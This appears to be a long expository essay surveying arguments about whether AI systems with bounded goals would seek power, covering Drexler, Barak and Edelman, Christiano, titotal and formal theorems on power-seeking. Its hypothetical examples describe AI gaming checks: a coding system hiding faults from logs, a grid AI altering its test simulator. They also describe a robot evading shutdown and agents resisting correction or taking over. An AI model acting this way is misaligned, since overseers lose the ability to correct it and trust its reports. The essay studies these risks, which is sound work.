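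Drexler's main example is machine translation. A translation system takes in one string of text and returns another. Knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives would improve its translations, so he expects these systems eventually to contain far more knowledge about the world than any person has. But more knowledge doesn't broaden the task. Developers don't have to define the task formally, because the training data and the measures of quality and cost define it implicitly.

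Drexler challenges Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis using Bostrom's own "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Drexler argues that a superintelligence can therefore have a bounded goal, and that instrumental convergence applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system that will finish its task in a second gains nothing by acquiring resources or protecting itself, and developers can train it not to waste effort on either.

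Drexler reports a remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky that seems to count against this. Around 1990, Minsky pointed out that a machine with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue it by converting all the resources it could reach into chess-playing machinery. The same seems true of producing the best possible translation. Suppose a translation made with *n* units of computing scores 100 − 100/*n* for quality. If only quality counts, more computing always raises the score, and going from 1,000 units to 2,000 raises it from 99.9 to 99.95. If each unit also takes a point off the score, the best choice is 10 units, for a score of 100 − 10 − 10 = 80, and any further computing lowers the score.

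Drexler relies on the second kind of score, since developers want translations to be cheap as well as good. A cost term would not stop a machine from taking more computing power if it could use a stranger's computer for free. But a translator only produces text, and it does a limited amount of computation for each sentence without comparing ways to get more computing power. Most of the protection therefore comes from limits on the search and on the available actions, not from the goal. Premise 3 of the genie argument, that the machine searches widely for the action with the best score, is false of the translator.

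Translation is an unusually favourable case. Drexler says that essentially all practical tasks are or can be bounded in scope and duration, but he doesn't say how many would fit this pattern as naturally as translation does. In his talk, he chose a harder example, AI for planning and fighting battles. Some of the AI services would be agents, but with bounded tasks, and commanders would choose between strategic plans because they have time to do so and wouldn't want to give up their power. His report also describes a system that he would not trust. It has an open-ended goal, to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It learns by trial and error and has full access to the internet, so it might bet on a fall in prices and then crash a power grid.

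Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, found much of this persuasive but doubted that services would be enough. Planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, offers few past cases to learn from and seems to require common sense from many fields. Developers might train a system for such work in simulated worlds, and agent-like drives could emerge by accident, as they did in human evolution. Alexander also imagined a paperclip service, built on the technology of the time, that would study how people had got paperclips in the past and help them make paperclips 10% more effectively. Bostrom's machine would do far better, so Alexander expected pressure to build it eventually. Drexler disagrees because he thinks a collection of services could provide everything such a machine would be useful for.

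### Short-term and long-term goals

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related case based on limits of time. They call a goal "long-term" if it needs planning on the scale of taking over the world, across many years and many other agents. Designing a bridge, winning a game of chess and choosing shares to hold for a week are short-term goals, while maximising a company's value over the next decade is long-term. Systems with short-term goals can still act in the world, for example by driving cars.

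Barak and Edelman's argument still applies if someone builds a long-term AI, because that AI would have to compete with people assisted by short-term AIs. For humanity to lose control, long-term systems would have to be much more useful than short-term ones in several important fields. Barak and Edelman doubt this because events further in the future are harder to predict, so extra intelligence helps less. They expect an AI engineer to have a large advantage over human engineers, but an AI chief executive to have little or none over human executives.

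They also thought long-term goals would be hard to train. Suppose a system receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. The system reaches the reward about 35% of the time in a 10-step task, 0.5% of the time in a 50-step task, and once in about 38,000 attempts in a 100-step task. At the time, reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games and simple settings, so they expected developers to keep training powerful systems on short-term objectives.

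A system trained in this way need not sacrifice anything now for a later gain. Barak and Edelman's example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word of a text. If GPT-3 aimed for the highest total score over a long text of its own, it could write "blah" about ten times, accept low scores for the first few, and then score almost perfectly by continuing, because each new "blah" would be easy to predict. It doesn't do this, because its training scored each prediction separately. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that training on short tasks might still produce long-term goals by accident, but they think preventing this would be easier than giving a long-term system the right goals.

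In his reply, Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined work, and that deliberately building narrow systems could significantly delay the point at which alignment failures become fatal, though not indefinitely. But he thought the accident in the footnote was much more likely than Barak and Edelman did.

In one scenario, an AI system writes software for a business, which scores each program by what users report and what the logs record in the first hour. A program that hides its faults from the logs could then score as well as a good one. Weeks later the business discovers some of the tampering and adds these cases to the training data as examples of what not to do. The system learns either not to tamper at all or to avoid only the tampering that people will eventually notice. If it learns the second lesson, it has a goal that depends on what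 happens long after the first hour. Christiano imagined that 95% of candidate systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever they can, while 5% have long-term goals and behave well for now. Punishing the tampering would leave only the 5%. He guessed a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

Another participant replied that a business whose AI tampers with its records, like one with a dishonest employee, has good reason to look for the cause because it bears much of the loss itself. Barak suggested dividing the work between separate systems and judging each by a simple measure, such as how much faster a website loads. Christiano feared that this would be like asking people who know nothing about software to supervise Amazon's senior engineers, if those engineers cared only about looking good that day.

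This disagreement is about whether a system trained on short tasks will have a short-term goal. If it does, Barak and Edelman's conclusion is strong, because the system has no reason to start a plan whose benefits come only after its task has ended. It could still do harm within the task, as the tampering in the first hour shows.

### The hidden premise in the game of loopholes

The most direct attack on the genie argument was *Chaining the evil genie* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer titotal. It describes a game common in introductions to AI risk. A newcomer suggests the goal "maximise paperclips without displeasing humans", and the expert answers that the AI will inject everyone with a pleasure drug. The newcomer forbids injections, and the expert suggests knockout gas. After a few rounds the newcomer gives up, and both conclude that adding conditions is pointless.

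According to titotal, the game shows that some AIs could threaten human existence and that most would be misaligned. But the conclusion also needs an unstated premise, which titotal calls the "unbeatability hypothesis". It holds that the probability of a successful AI takeover never falls below some high figure, however many constraints people add. Finding a new loophole after each constraint is not evidence for this hypothesis, because the new loophole may be harder to use. If the probability of takeover falls from 99% after the first attempt to 90% after the second and 80% after the third, the exercise is more like debugging a program than having a hopeless argument with a genie.

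An AI needs ability X to take over the world without constraints, and a higher ability Y to do it with them. Titotal argues that designers can add constraints until Y is far above X and above anything the first artificial general intelligences will reach, since more capable systems are harder to build. The probability that an early system takes over would then be very small. The analogy is to a marathon, which titotal could probably finish after some training, but not in under two hours with broken legs.

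This is a good reply to the game, but refuting the unbeatability hypothesis would not establish titotal's own conclusion. A probability that falls from 99% to 90% to 80% might continue to 75%, 73% and 72% and never reach 70%. Whether it keeps falling depends on which constraints people add. The marathon comparison also covers only constraints that make a takeover harder. A cap on the number of paperclips leaves the machine just as able to take over the world and changes only what it would gain.

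### What a cap changes

The simplest of titotal's three strategies is to give the AI no credit for output beyond a set amount. An AI that has a paperclip machine and must make exactly one paperclip seems to have no reason to take over the world. Suppose instead that it must make a million, and that an ordinary factory would do this 99% of the time and otherwise produce nothing. An AI that tried to take over the world could make 10³⁰ paperclips if it succeeded, but would make none if it failed. The table gives the expected number of paperclips that earn credit.

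| | Ordinary factory, 99% | Takeover, 50% | Takeover, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 990,000 | 5 × 10²⁹ | about 10³⁰ |
| Cap of one million | 990,000 | 500,000 | 999,000 |

Without a cap, an AI could gain so much from a takeover that it would be worth attempting with a one in a trillion trillion chance of success. The cap makes a takeover that succeeds half the time much worse than using the factory. This is a major improvement, and it requires no list of human values. But under the cap the AI chooses whichever plan is more likely to succeed, so the cap stops protecting anyone once a takeover is more reliable than the factory.

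The cap also has to be close to what the machine can achieve by ordinary means. In the discussion of the post, titotal said that even a cap of a trillion would reduce the expected gain from a takeover by about 50 orders of magnitude. That is true, but if the factory can make only a million paperclips, a takeover that would produce the full trillion is still the better choice whenever its chance of success is above about one in a million.

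The machine could also combine the two methods by using the factory first and attempting a takeover only if the factory fails. This would raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.5% (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5), and one order in a hundred would lead to an attempted takeover. The machine would have to detect the failure early enough to respond, so a short deadline would make this plan harder to carry out.

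Another of titotal's suggestions is to replace "maximise the probability of X" with "make X happen with a probability over Y%". Used as a stopping rule at 95%, this would let the machine accept the factory plan without a backup, but the machine would also accept the takeover that succeeds 99.9% of the time.

### Time limits and a counter of deaths

The second strategy limits time. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible in one minute, the number of paperclips is open-ended, but a factory for self-replicating machines is useless unless the AI can build it within the minute. A time limit also restricts deception, because an AI with a month to work cannot spend twenty years hiding and growing more powerful. The designers need a task that takes less time than conquering humanity, and titotal suggests dividing longer tasks into pieces.

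The third strategy gives credit for a paperclip only while a count of deaths is zero. The AI could check each action and add to the count if the action is more than, say, 90% likely to kill someone. It could also compare how long people would live with and without the action. Every ten minutes, it could estimate the probability that its actions so far, taken together, have caused a death. Saving lives never reduces the count, so the AI cannot make up for killing one person by rescuing five.

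In titotal's view, even if the AI tried to imprison everyone instead of killing them, it could hardly do so without a single death. Suppose it put seven billion brains in jars, and each operation had only a one in a billion chance of killing the patient. The chance that nobody died would be *e*⁻⁷, or about one in 1,100. People might also die attacking the AI's defences or resisting capture.

This is the best argument in the post, because the constraint becomes harder to satisfy as the takeover affects more people. The argument is weaker against an AI that needs to control only a few people. To finish an order of paperclips, a machine might have to lock three operators out of a control room for an afternoon, which it could probably do without killing anyone.

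According to titotal, anyone who knew about the counter could also stop the AI by killing somebody and announcing it. That might deter a takeover, but it would allow blackmail too. An AI that could lose all its future points to a stranger's threat would have a reason to watch strangers closely or hide what it was doing.

### The combined goal

Each strategy has a known gap. A capped machine might seize power to prevent interruptions. A machine with a deadline might release self-replicating devices that keep running after it shuts down. One that must not kill might hide on a distant planet until it could hold everyone on Earth frozen in time. So titotal combines all three strategies in one goal: build at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within the next year, without directly or indirectly causing any death or shortening the lives of any group of people by more than ten years.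 An AI that hid would run out of time, the ban on causing deaths would rule out the devices because they would kill someone, and the AI would have no reason to keep people frozen after the year ended.

The clauses are less precise than they look. "At most a million" permits zero, so a machine scored only on compliance can satisfy it by making no paperclips, which is safe but useless to the owner. If the machine instead earns a point for each paperclip up to a million, it will again act to raise the probability that it has made the full million.

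The budget is one cent per paperclip, and it limits money spent, not resources used. If the wire turned out to cost $12,000, the machine could complete the order within budget only by getting some of the wire without paying for it, perhaps by theft.

The one-year deadline rules out decades of preparation, but a very capable machine might not need that long. The claim that frozen people would thaw afterwards holds only if keeping them frozen takes continued work.

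The effect of the clause on shortened lives depends on how the machine counts lost time. If it adds up everyone's losses, a million people who each lose a little over five minutes have lost ten years between them, which smoke from an ordinary factory might cause. If the limit applies to each person separately, the machine could shorten everyone's life by nine years without exceeding it.

The ban on causing death raises the most difficult problem, because it may make a bounded goal open-ended. In the talk that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky repeated the computer scientist Peter Norvig's observation that Asimov's other laws of robotics would never matter, because there is always some tiny possibility of harm that triggers the First Law. titotal's clause is narrower, since it does not require the machine to save people from dangers it didn't create, but the word "indirectly" still covers a great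 deal. Suppose that each paperclip has a one in a hundred million chance of ever contributing to a death, perhaps because a child swallows it. For a million paperclips, the total risk is about 1%. If the machine would lose its whole score over any such death, it could gain almost as much by tracking every paperclip and supervising the people who use them as by making an unreliable factory reliable. The deaths could also happen decades later, so the clause would remove the time limit.

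The 90% threshold prevents this. A 1% risk doesn't add to the count, so the machine gains nothing by reducing it. But the threshold is far too permissive for single actions. Ten actions that each had an 80% chance of killing someone would all pass the first check, even though the chance that nobody died would be about one in ten million. The ten-minute review would catch them, which is a good reason to use several checks at once. But the review relies on the machine's own estimate. If that estimate is 50%, an investigation that settled the matter would have an even chance of ending the machine's supply of points, so the machine would do better not to investigate.

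None of these gaps obviously leads to human extinction, and titotal predicted that readers would find gaps. He challenged them to propose a loophole, guess the next constraint, get round that one too, and then ask whether the final plan was far harder to carry out than the first. Most of the plans above either become far harder or would do much less harm than a takeover. Repairing the clauses would take judgement, but it is a much smaller task than writing down an entire human morality.

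### Constraints that fail together

A commenter on the post objected that a long list of constraints is weaker than it looks. If a red brick wall has a 50% chance of failing, adding a blue brick wall doesn't reduce the risk to 25%, because whatever gets through the first will probably get through the second. Similarly, people came up with all the constraints, so a method that nobody thought of might avoid them all.

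The figure of 25% is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the machine finds a way to defeat every barrier at once, for example by changing the records on which they all depend. If each barrier still fails 50% of the time overall, and failures are otherwise independent, two barriers fail together about 31% of the time. Ten fully independent barriers would all fail about once in a thousand times, but ten barriers with this shared weakness would all fail about 20% of the time, and adding more of the same kind would never bring the figure below 20%.

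The commenter had said that nobody could make medieval France arbitrarily hard to invade by adding archers and walls, and titotal replied that conquering it in one second, including preparation, would be close to impossible. People also build the AI, an advantage the French did not have over invading armies. The one-second limit is an exception to the commenter's rule, since an attacker who can defeat any wall may still be unable to do anything useful in a second. It also shows why, as another commenter argued, a few well-chosen constraints may be better than many.

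Others thought titotal underestimated how capable the first general systems would be, either because the systems would improve themselves very quickly or because speed alone would make them superior. titotal doubted that rapid improvement was likely and pointed out that even a superintelligence cannot do what physics forbids. titotal also argued that a fast thinker with paranoid delusions would still fail to conquer the world. These replies give reasons to think a takeover by an early system is less likely, but they don't include the estimate of Y that the argument needs.

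### Useful work in short runs

A limit that makes it impossible for an AI to take over may also make it impossible for the AI to do its job. One commenter argued that an AI that considers only the next minute will be bad at long-term planning, and that one with only small goals can't solve problems that nobody knows how to break into small pieces. Developers who accepted such limits could lose to developers who didn't. titotal answered that nearly every application will have some constraints that greatly reduce the risk without giving up much, and that developers have their own reasons to want them, including lawsuits and regulation. For instance, paperclip production could be capped at a trillion, since nobody needs more. titotal's answer seems right for manufacturing and translation, but less so for running a company. However, Barak and Edelman expect AI to offer the least advantage in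 that kind of long-term work.

titotal's other answer is to run the machine again. An owner who wants more paperclips can start a new copy after the last one shuts down, and frequent shutdowns are desirable in themselves. The small risk in each run adds up, however, as it did over the quantilizing robot's many deliveries.

The runs may also add up to an open-ended project even though each has a modest goal, depending on what each run is scored on. A copy that earns points only for its own paperclips has no reason to leave stolen wire or a hidden message for the next copy, just as GPT-3 has no reason to write "blah" now for the sake of later predictions. If the score includes the company's future output, every copy has a reason to help the others, and limiting a single run does little to limit the project.

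Even if no copy cares about the others, the company that orders the runs may want to grow without limit. Drexler accepts that an economy full of bounded services would still tend to acquire resources and improve its technology, as today's economy does, but he denies that this makes it a single agent with a plan. The distinction is reasonable, but it moves the question of limits from the machine to the people and institutions that choose its tasks.

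All of these arguments concern outer alignment, which means choosing an objective whose pursuit would be acceptable. titotal leaves aside most of inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its makers chose. For example, a time limit based on a computer's clock may teach the machine to change the clock. titotal suggests that extra constraints could make this too difficult before time runs out. Christiano's example is harder to address with constraints, because the trained system ends up with a different goal, which would not include the limits its makers wrote.

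### Who made the error

titotal directs the charge at introductory accounts of AI risk and expects some readers to call it a straw man. It would be one if it were aimed at Bostrom, who discussed both capped goals and possible remedies. Drexler describes Bostrom's arguments as "carefully qualified" and says that others have sometimes misconstrued how far they reach. The over-verification problem was also already an answer to titotal's question about why a machine with a modest order would want more power.

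Yudkowsky also considered bounded goals, and the cauldron was his example of one. Even in that example, the worst outcome depended on the robot's power. In the talk MIRI transcribed, the robot uses very large volumes of water if it has "access to galactic-scale technology". He also spent years on designs for limited tasks, which suggests he thought some constraints could help.

The charge better fits his earlier claim, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. That claim rules out a wish that is safe because it is small, and a reader who knew only the burning-building example could easily conclude that every limit fails the way the ban on explosions does. Introductions that stop after a few rounds of finding loopholes encourage the same conclusion.

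Bostrom and titotal contradict each other less on bounded goals than the tone of the dispute suggests. Bostrom assumes a machine so far ahead that nobody can stop it, so in titotal's terms its ability may already be above Y. titotal expects the first general systems to be well below Y and thinks people should use the time before systems reach Y to add constraints.

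## Formal results on whether limited goals lead to seeking power, 2021 to 2026

Bostrom and titotal argued mainly from examples, which can't show how common a danger is. From 2021, researchers tried to prove general results about which agents seek power. Alexander Turner, whose AUP method penalises power-seeking, proved with several colleagues that in a range of simple environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to stay switched on and keep its options open. His dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from this that, since most goals conflict with people's, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". Whether this conclusion covers an agent with a bounded goal depends on what "most" is a majority of.

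### One way to be off and three ways to stay on

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to agents that don't behave optimally. Its introductory example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him immediately, but if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple, so he has two ways to survive and one way to die.

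A slightly larger case shows how the proof works. Suppose the delivery robot's owner walks over to switch it off. If the robot waits, it ends the day switched off. If it drives away, it can end the day at the depot, in the park or by the river. The utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off has the highest utility in six of them, so a maximiser waits in those six and drives away in the other 18.

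The proof reaches this ratio without listing the cases. In any order where being off is best, swapping the utilities of being off and the depot makes the depot best, so the robot drives away. Swapping with the park or the river has the same effect. Each of the six orders that favour being off therefore produces three that favour driving away. No order appears twice, because the best outcome shows which swap was made, and undoing that swap gives back only one original order.

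Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions "retargetable" if swaps like these reverse the decision. They prove that if *n* different swaps reverse the decision for every order favouring the smaller set of outcomes, then at least *n* times as many orders favour the larger set. In the robot's case, *n* is three. The theorem assumes that every swapped order is also a possible goal for the agent.

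It does not assume that the agent is good at optimising. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the majority also holds for agents that minimise utility, for a quantilizer, and for a satisficer that picks at random among all outcomes above a threshold. In the Pac-Man example, they use utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3. Death falls below the threshold in two of the six orders, and Pac-Man then always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both pass, and he survives half the time. (The caption to these figures says that two-thirds of the orders favour survival, but for the satisficer it is one-third, and the rest are ties.)

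Averaged over all 24 orders, a robot that satisfices in this way drives away three-quarters of the time, as often as the maximiser does. Each outcome has each utility equally often, so each is the final choice in a quarter of cases. The average is therefore the same for any threshold that at least one outcome passes.

Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, and so more prone to produce agents that seek power. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, far more screens are possible after the player has left the first room than before, so a maximiser leaves the room for most ways of rewarding the final screen. But a weak learning algorithm that never finds the way out will stay there whatever the reward, so it isn't retargetable.

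### Most goals and a chosen goal

The theorem counts goals but doesn't give the probability that a particular agent will have one of them. If the robot's makers want it to be off at the end of the day, they can give that outcome the highest utility, and it will wait for its owner regardless of the 18 orders in which it would have driven away.

Turner and Tadepalli give a similar example. If an agent in Montezuma's Revenge gets a reward of 1 for the opening state and 0 for everything else, any reasonable learning algorithm will teach it to stay put. They point out that a good enough algorithm would also teach it to finish the game if someone moved the reward to the end. This shows that the training method is flexible, but it doesn't make the agent with the first reward any more likely to leave the opening state.

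Turner's conclusion about resisting correction therefore also depends on the assumption that the agent's goal resembles a random draw from the goals he counts. A goal that someone chose because it requires very little is unlikely to resemble such a draw.

But a capped goal can still lead to seeking power. Suppose the robot's goal gives 1 to some of the four outcomes and 0 to the others. The table shows how many goals of this kind are possible.

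| Outcomes that satisfy the goal | Possible goals | Robot must be off | Either will do | Robot must stay on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Two | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Three | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| All four | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If only one outcome satisfies the goal, the robot must stay on in three cases out of four, as with the uncapped utilities. That share falls to a half, a quarter and then zero as more outcomes satisfy the goal. The robot doesn't have to stay on if being off is one of those outcomes, which is more likely when there are more of them.

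A robot delivering a parcel can lose its reason to stay on during the day, because once the parcel is delivered, it stays delivered even if the robot is off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly notes that survival is useful to a coffee-fetching machine only until it has fetched the coffee, whereas goals of broader scope lead to larger and longer-lasting subgoals.

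When staying on and being off would both satisfy the goal, the robot's behavior depends on how it breaks ties, as the paperclip machine's does after its deadline. If all four outcomes satisfy the goal and the robot picks one at random, it drives away three-quarters of the time, because three of the four involve staying on. Making "off" the default would prevent this.

A quantilizer can also escape the theorem. The version Turner and Tadepalli analyse draws from all available options equally, whereas the original design draws from behavior its makers trust. Suppose the trusted behavior is to wait for the owner 97% of the time, and the robot picks from the best 10% of that behavior. It can then drive away at most 0.03 / 0.1 = 30% of the time, whatever the utilities. Swapping utilities between options can't make driving away more likely than waiting, so the robot isn't retargetable in the sense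 the theorem requires.

The size of the majority also depends on which outcomes we count as different. If the robot could choose to be switched off at the depot, in the park or by the river, there would be three ways to be off and three to stay on, so the majority would disappear.

Counting goals becomes more relevant if makers can't reliably give a machine the goal they have chosen. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable agent might pursue goals it developed in training, and that different rewards would produce different goals. If training produced goals completely at random, the odds of three to one would apply. But a robot trained to deliver parcels by noon seems more likely to end up with a slightly wrong deadline than with the goal of sitting by the river.

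### An agent with random desires

In "Instrumental Divergence", Gallow calls it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. He sets that concern aside and asks what would follow if the desires of Sia, his imaginary superintelligent agent, were random.

Gallow assumes that Sia assigns a number, its utility, to each "world", a complete way that things might turn out. The numbers are drawn at random, independently of one another. They all have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above it as below it. A world includes Sia's own actions, so she might dislike an action for its own sake. Gallow notes that many earlier formal studies, including Turner's, leave this out. Sia chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.

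When Sia has only two actions to choose between, she is equally likely to prefer either one, because every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image that reverses her preference. In the mirror image, each world that was above the average is the same distance below it, and vice versa. So if only one of the actions would make her richer or more powerful, random desires make her no more likely to prefer it.

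Gallow does find three biases when Sia has more options or faces a series of choices. The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. The value of an action with a certain result is a single random draw, while the value of an action that leads to either of two worlds with equal probability is the average of two draws. Averages vary less, with a spread 71% as large (1/√2) if desires are normally distributed. An action whose value varies more is more often the best of several, and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three actions, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

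The second bias is towards Sia keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. She could reach three worlds, and she changes her desires only if the best one is where she changes them and gets *a*. If the values she assigns to the three worlds are all drawn from the same distribution, this happens a third of the time, so she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

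The third bias is towards actions that leave the agent more choices later. If the robot had random desires and could pick its destination after driving away, it would drive away three-quarters of the time, because it would stay only if it preferred being off to all three other outcomes. If chance picked the destination instead, it would drive away half the time.

Gallow finds no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which are survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Sia can't easily predict what she will do after improving her own mind, so the first bias may even count against cognitive enhancement. A preference for more choices also isn't the same as a preference for survival. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying and the same choice again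 if she lives. With random desires, she is much more likely to start with roulette, because more of her possible plans begin that way.

Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. An action can become more likely because of a bias and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. The biases can also conflict, since an action that opens up many choices may leave a lot to chance. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that he had "no idea" which would prevail in a particular case.

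A bounded goal almost never occurs in Gallow's model, because he draws each world's value from a continuous range and the probability that any two worlds have the same value is therefore zero. A goal such as "one parcel by noon" gives the same value to an enormous number of worlds. So does the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, because it ranks worlds with the same number of paperclips equally. Gallow's results therefore aren't direct evidence about either goal. They weaken the argument that we should expect disaster when we know nothing about a machine's goal. They don't affect Bostrom's argument about a million paperclips, because it starts from a stated goal.

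### Replies on power and goal preservation

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad, like Gallow, distinguishes what would help an agent from what it is likely to pursue. He denies that the existing theorems support much concern about catastrophe.

Tarsney (2025) replied to both philosophers in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof, because the earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals or its surroundings. His framework allows any finite tree of choices and chance events. It treats every outcome alike, rules out no utility function and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. He concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals in this setting, but that this may predict little, because it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing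 its goal.

Tarsney makes an important exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Absolute power would let an agent bring about any outcome, so the agent could easily rank it above the alternatives, whatever its goal. This partly supports Bostrom, whose machine has a decisive strategic advantage. The exception matters less for a capped goal that ordinary methods nearly always achieve, because absolute power could add very little.

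Gallow confirms only one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation, and that is also in dispute. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This argument is about what counts as irrational, and Sia would still keep her desires in most of Gallow's cases, because she ranks the worlds by her present desires before deciding whether to change them.

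### How much a designer would have to say

Turner and Gallow both study goals in general. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy instead study an objective that someone has specified.

In this model, a designer's true preferences give each outcome a score between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent gets a "proxy reward", an approximation that might come from hand-written code or people's ratings. The proxy scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about, which is what "consequentialist" means here. The agent knows how its environment works and follows the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

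Marklund and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much information the proxy contains about the true preferences. Mutual information is counted in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. It is a lower limit on how much the designer has to tell the agent.

They call an expected result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which the designer sets between the performance levels of two kinds of agent. The first knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second understands its environment perfectly but maximises a reward that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. If it were superintelligent, it would rearrange the world into something that people might not recognise.

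The main theorem says that to stay above the threshold, the proxy needs at least this much information:

bits ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If this probability varies between outcomes, *p* is the highest value. *D* measures how far the threshold is above the result of maximising an unrelated reward. The theorem assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to how good it is.

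The proof is easiest to follow in a simplified case from the paper. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which group that will be, and the agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy rates highest. For the agent's choice to be safe half the time, the proxy's top-rated outcome has to be safe in about half of the groups. A random pick is safe only one time in a thousand, so this takes about four bits per group, or four million bits in total.

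Marklund and colleagues consider an AI that maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored by a proxy based on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. The AI loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent, including all its future data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The designer could fix any one failure after discovering it, but there would be too many to list in advance. This is premise 6 of the genie argument, with an estimate of how long the list of conditions would have to be.

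### Whether a yes-or-no goal meets the conditions

Marklund and colleagues don't discuss capped goals, but their definition of a proxy allows ties, so their theorem covers a score of 1 for a parcel delivered by noon and 0 otherwise. Such a score also contains very little information. If the other conditions hold, the theorem predicts a catastrophe despite the cap.

The condition that scores are independent looks doubtful for modest tasks. It makes two mornings that differ only in the position of a leaf as unrelated in value as an ordinary morning and a massacre. Marklund and colleagues relax this condition by sorting outcomes into clusters that each have a single score, with scores independent between clusters. Then *p* becomes the probability of reaching some outcome in a cluster. They argue that *p* would usually remain tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable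 together.

But "the parcel arrives and the morning is otherwise ordinary" describes a cluster of outcomes that the robot could reach on almost any day. If *p* is close to 1, the requirement in the simplified case falls from four million bits to about four. This removes the reason for thinking the task is impossible, but it doesn't prove that the goal is safe, since four bits is only a minimum and the designer would still need to convey what "ordinary" means. A cure for cancer is different, because nobody can name in advance a familiar cluster that contains one.

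The other important condition is how the agent breaks ties. When several plans have the same expected proxy reward, the agent consults a fixed list of all possible results, each with its probabilities, and chooses the first one it can achieve. The list is unrelated to the designer's preferences.

The effect of this rule is clearest for the least demanding goal possible, which gives every outcome the same score. In the simplified case, the agent takes the first attainable outcome on the list, which is safe only one time in a thousand. The simplified case also permits a plan chosen without any information from the designer to be safe 90% of the time. If that were so, and the agent broke ties by taking the first plan on a fixed list of *plans*, it would be safe 90% of the time and the theorem would be false. The theorem therefore needs the rule about outcomes, which rules out making harmless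 behavior the default, the obvious precaution for a capped goal.

A default helps only when plans tie. An exact maximiser ranks the slightly more reliable reckless delivery above the considerate one, so it chooses the reckless one and never uses the default. If it instead accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, both plans pass and the default can select the considerate one.

### Limited pressure

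Exact maximisation also separates the catastrophe theorem from a more hopeful result in the same paper. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts by giving equal probability to each of the best plans available to someone who knows nothing. It then reweights them by expected proxy reward, using the same exponential formula as the agent with the railway switches, with λ in place of *k* for the optimisation pressure. They prove that, however few bits the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some λ for which the agent does better than it would in ignorance, a result they call Goldilocks' Law.

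The proof uses a proxy that is mostly noise but slightly reflects the true preferences. With no pressure, the agent performs exactly as well as an ignorant one. A slight increase in λ makes good plans slightly more likely on average, so performance rises, provided that some of the starting plans are better than others. This shows that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them, and the improvement could be tiny.

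An invented example shows both the benefit of limited pressure and the effect of a cap. Suppose that of 1,000 starting plans, 500 deliver the parcel considerately and have a true value of 0.8, while 499 achieve nothing and have a true value of 0.4. The remaining plan delivers the parcel faster but does terrible damage, with a true value of −1. An open-ended proxy gives 1 to the considerate plans, 0 to the useless ones and 2 to the damaging one. A capped proxy gives 1 to any plan that delivers the parcel. The table shows the average true value.

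| λ | Open-ended proxy | Capped proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 10 | −0.96 | 0.80 |

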